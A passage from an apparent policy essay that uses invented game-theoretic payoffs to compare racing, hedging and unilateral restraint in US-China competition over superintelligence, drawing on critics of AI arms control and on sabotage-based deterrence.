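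For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman think both governments would prefer mutual restraint to winning. In their illustration, each government gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it develops superintelligence alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. By the method used in the trust game above, a government with these payoffs should hold back if it is only about 11% confident that its rival will. This is why they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

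Another of their examples shows why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build its own. An agreement could change that decision if verification brought the chance of a secret Chinese project below 10%.

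Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs to reflect the dangers of a race, doubts that the winner could dominate, and the benefits of cooperation. Their revised payoffs are 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a government would need to be about 33% confident that its rival will hold back before restraint becomes the better choice. They ask readers to rely only on the ranking of the payoffs, so this percentage isn't an estimate of how much trust a real government would need.

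Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing can be self-fulfilling, because the rival concludes that mutual restraint is impossible and that it must race too. In 2025 they thought that no true race had begun, partly because many leading models were still open. That evidence is now weaker, since MacCarthy reported in July 2026 that China was moving toward keeping its most capable models closed for fear that the United States would use them to attack Chinese networks.

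A race could also lead to conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. The Cairo Review essay suggests this could happen if Beijing acted against the island because it thought American companies were close to AGI.

These are good reasons not to race to superintelligence, but they don't rule out every kind of lead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish such a race from the older American policy of keeping a general technological advantage. They also say that one side can build confidence by credibly committing to cooperate if the other does, which is the purpose of a standing offer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, so their argument leaves the expansionist case open.

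The United States could also use a lead to pause for longer, which the critics could support. In Gan's simulations, halving the spread of American knowledge to China and using the extra three months to extend a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 18%. If the United States instead used those months to build more capable AI, it would lose this benefit and the critics would be right.

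### Would China use the offer to stall?

Other critics think that any offer would help China cheat. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because the law would make them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They see the same pattern in German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet nuclear arms control. China is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain most from slowing everyone else down while it sped up.

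The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. It reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. That view is weak evidence of hostile aims, because a government that mainly wanted security could hold it too. The R Street Institute would talk to China but sign no agreement, because AI has no equivalent of the naval tonnage that older treaties limited, and a research programme that complies with an agreement looks the same as one that violates it.

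The Cold War record supports only part of this case. The Soviet Union cheated on a biological weapons treaty that had no inspections, but it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under one that did. The R Street Institute is right that inspectors would struggle to monitor research, but they can find the data centres that the largest training runs need. Dodge and Hochberg's point about the law is also partly encouraging, because Beijing has more reason to believe an American promise if American law would hold American companies to a treaty.

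Stalling by China would do little harm as long as the United States kept developing AI until China began to comply. The danger would come if China accepted a deal and then cheated. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust, since restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The Center for American Progress thinks it would be "far more foolish" not to find out whether China is willing to discuss pacing.

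Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, combines pressure with more equal terms. He expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. The mutual terms address China's reason for refusing, and the threat addresses its temptation to delay, but Beijing would have to believe that the throttling would stop once it agreed.

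### Could the threat of sabotage work better?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject both a voluntary moratorium and a national sprint. They consider reciprocal restraint implausible because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. They also think a treaty with no verification and no threat of force would be ineffective. But they think a secretive American project to build superintelligence would fail too, because China would detect it by satellite and respond before it was finished.

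Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Each great power would threaten to disable any AI project that might escape control or let a rival dominate it. A state could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. They think this threat already exists because large data centres are so hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

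Like a hedged strategy, MAIM doesn't require Washington to know what China wants. But it also limits how large a lead a hedged strategy can build. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI. If so, an American lead that grew too large would invite sabotage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence would last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, so developers would eventually be able to build dangerous AI without giant, easily targeted data centres. If companies learned to stop cyberattacks and sabotage, governments could threaten only missile strikes. A government might then strike a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a powerful system there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

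Under a hedged strategy, a government responds to cheating by resuming development, which is much less dangerous than attacking. That response may be too weak if the cheater is only weeks from a decisive advantage, and the government might then consider sabotage anyway. Hedging and the threat of sabotage could also support each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence could allow more time for cooperation, but warn that the hostility it created could undermine the talks.

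### How do the strategies compare?

The following table uses invented numbers to score racing, a hedge and open restraint (unilateral slowing). Only the differences within a column matter, because Washington can choose its strategy but not which kind of China it faces. The last column shows each strategy's largest regret, the most it could fall short of the best choice against the same kind of China.

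| Strategy | Security-seeking China | Expansionist China | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Open restraint | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Hedge, if a security-seeking China accepts | 7 | 5 | 2 |

If a government knew which type of rival China was, another strategy would always be better than the hedge. A security-seeking China would respond well to open restraint, without the expense of maintaining a lead, and offering restraint to an expansionist China would be wasted effort. But the hedge is never far from the best strategy for either type, so it suits a government that wants to limit the damage from its worst possible mistake.

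A government willing to estimate probabilities can compare averages instead. Let q be the chance that China is security-seeking. Racing is worth 6 − 2q on average, open restraint 9q and the hedge 5 + 2q. The hedge is best if q is between 25% and 71%. Racing is best below that range, and open restraint is best above it.

So far the example assumes that a security-seeking China always accepts. Suppose instead that it refuses with probability r, because it takes the offer for a trick or can't accept the terms. The United States then gets only 3. This is less than the 4 it would get by racing, because it has paid for an offer that failed and may now wrongly believe that China is hostile. The hedge is worth 7 − 4r on average against a security-seeking China, and 5 + (2 − 4r)q overall. It beats racing if

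q > 1/[4(1 − r)],

and it beats open restraint if

q < 5/(7 + 4r).

| Chance that a security-seeking China refuses (r) | The hedge is best if q is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% and 71% |
| 25% | 33% and 63% |
| 50% | 50% and 56% |
| More than about 54% | Never |

The range narrows quickly, so the case for hedging depends on how often mixed signals lead China to reject an offer it would otherwise accept. The low regret in the first table depends on this too. If a security-seeking China refuses, the hedge yields 3 when open restraint would have yielded 9. The regret is then 6, equal to the highest regret from open restraint.

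The 54% limit depends on how much a failed offer hurts the United States. If a refusal left the United States with a score of 4 instead of 3, no worse off than if it had raced, the limit would rise to 72%. If the hedge scored 4 instead of 5 against an expansionist China, perhaps because officials had softened export controls to protect the talks, the limit would fall to 33%.

Nobody knows the real value of r, but the reaction to recent American proposals suggests that it could be high. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese observers think Washington asks for guardrails to constrain others when its lead is small, and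 relies on pressure when its lead is large. Someone who believes this would be suspicious of an American offer whatever the size of the lead.

However, these observers were not judging a formal US government offer with equal terms. Beijing also released an updated AI risk framework around the time it rejected the American plan, so it may object more to the source of the proposal than to the idea that AI is dangerous. Chinese companies also give Washington reasons for doubt. According to a column in the Jewish World Review, only five of China's ten leading model developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year.

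Better terms could lower r, but they would also make an agreement less valuable to the United States. Suppose an agreement on equal delays is worth 7 to the United States, but a security-seeking China refuses it 60% of the time. The hedge then averages 4.6 against that type of rival, which is too low for it to be the best choice at any q. Under a shared capability limit, the United States would lose its lead, so an agreement might be worth only 6. But if a security-seeking China refused it just 20% of the time, the hedge would average 5.4 and would again be the best choice for a range of q. This assumes that the more generous terms would not also help an expansionist China that accepted and then cheated.

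### What does the example leave out?

The first omission is the chance that a race ends with nobody in control of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that rivalry could lead officials to accept a risk of 10% or more. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Suppose any race has a 20% chance of ending in loss of control, which scores 0, and the hedge leads to a race whenever China refuses or is expansionist. The hedge is then best when q is between 17% and 67% if r is 0, and between 35% and 48% if r is 50%. Once r exceeds about 62%, the hedge is never best. This risk strengthens the case for hedging over racing, but it also favors open restraint over hedging, because a security-seeking China that misreads a hedge can turn a safe situation into a race that might end in loss of control.

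A government that trusts the current Chinese leadership can still have a reason to hedge, because China's aims may change. Suppose Washington is certain that China is security-seeking today and would accept the offer, but thinks it might become expansionist while the agreement is in force. If the payoffs then moved to the right-hand column, open restraint would score 0 and the hedge 5. The hedge would be better than open restraint if the chance of this change was more than 29%.

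American policy might itself cause the change, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning about self-fulfilling races implies. The table can't show this because it compares strategies only against the same type of China. If lead-building makes China more likely to be expansionist, racing and hedging are both worse than they look here, racing probably more so because it includes no offer to stop.
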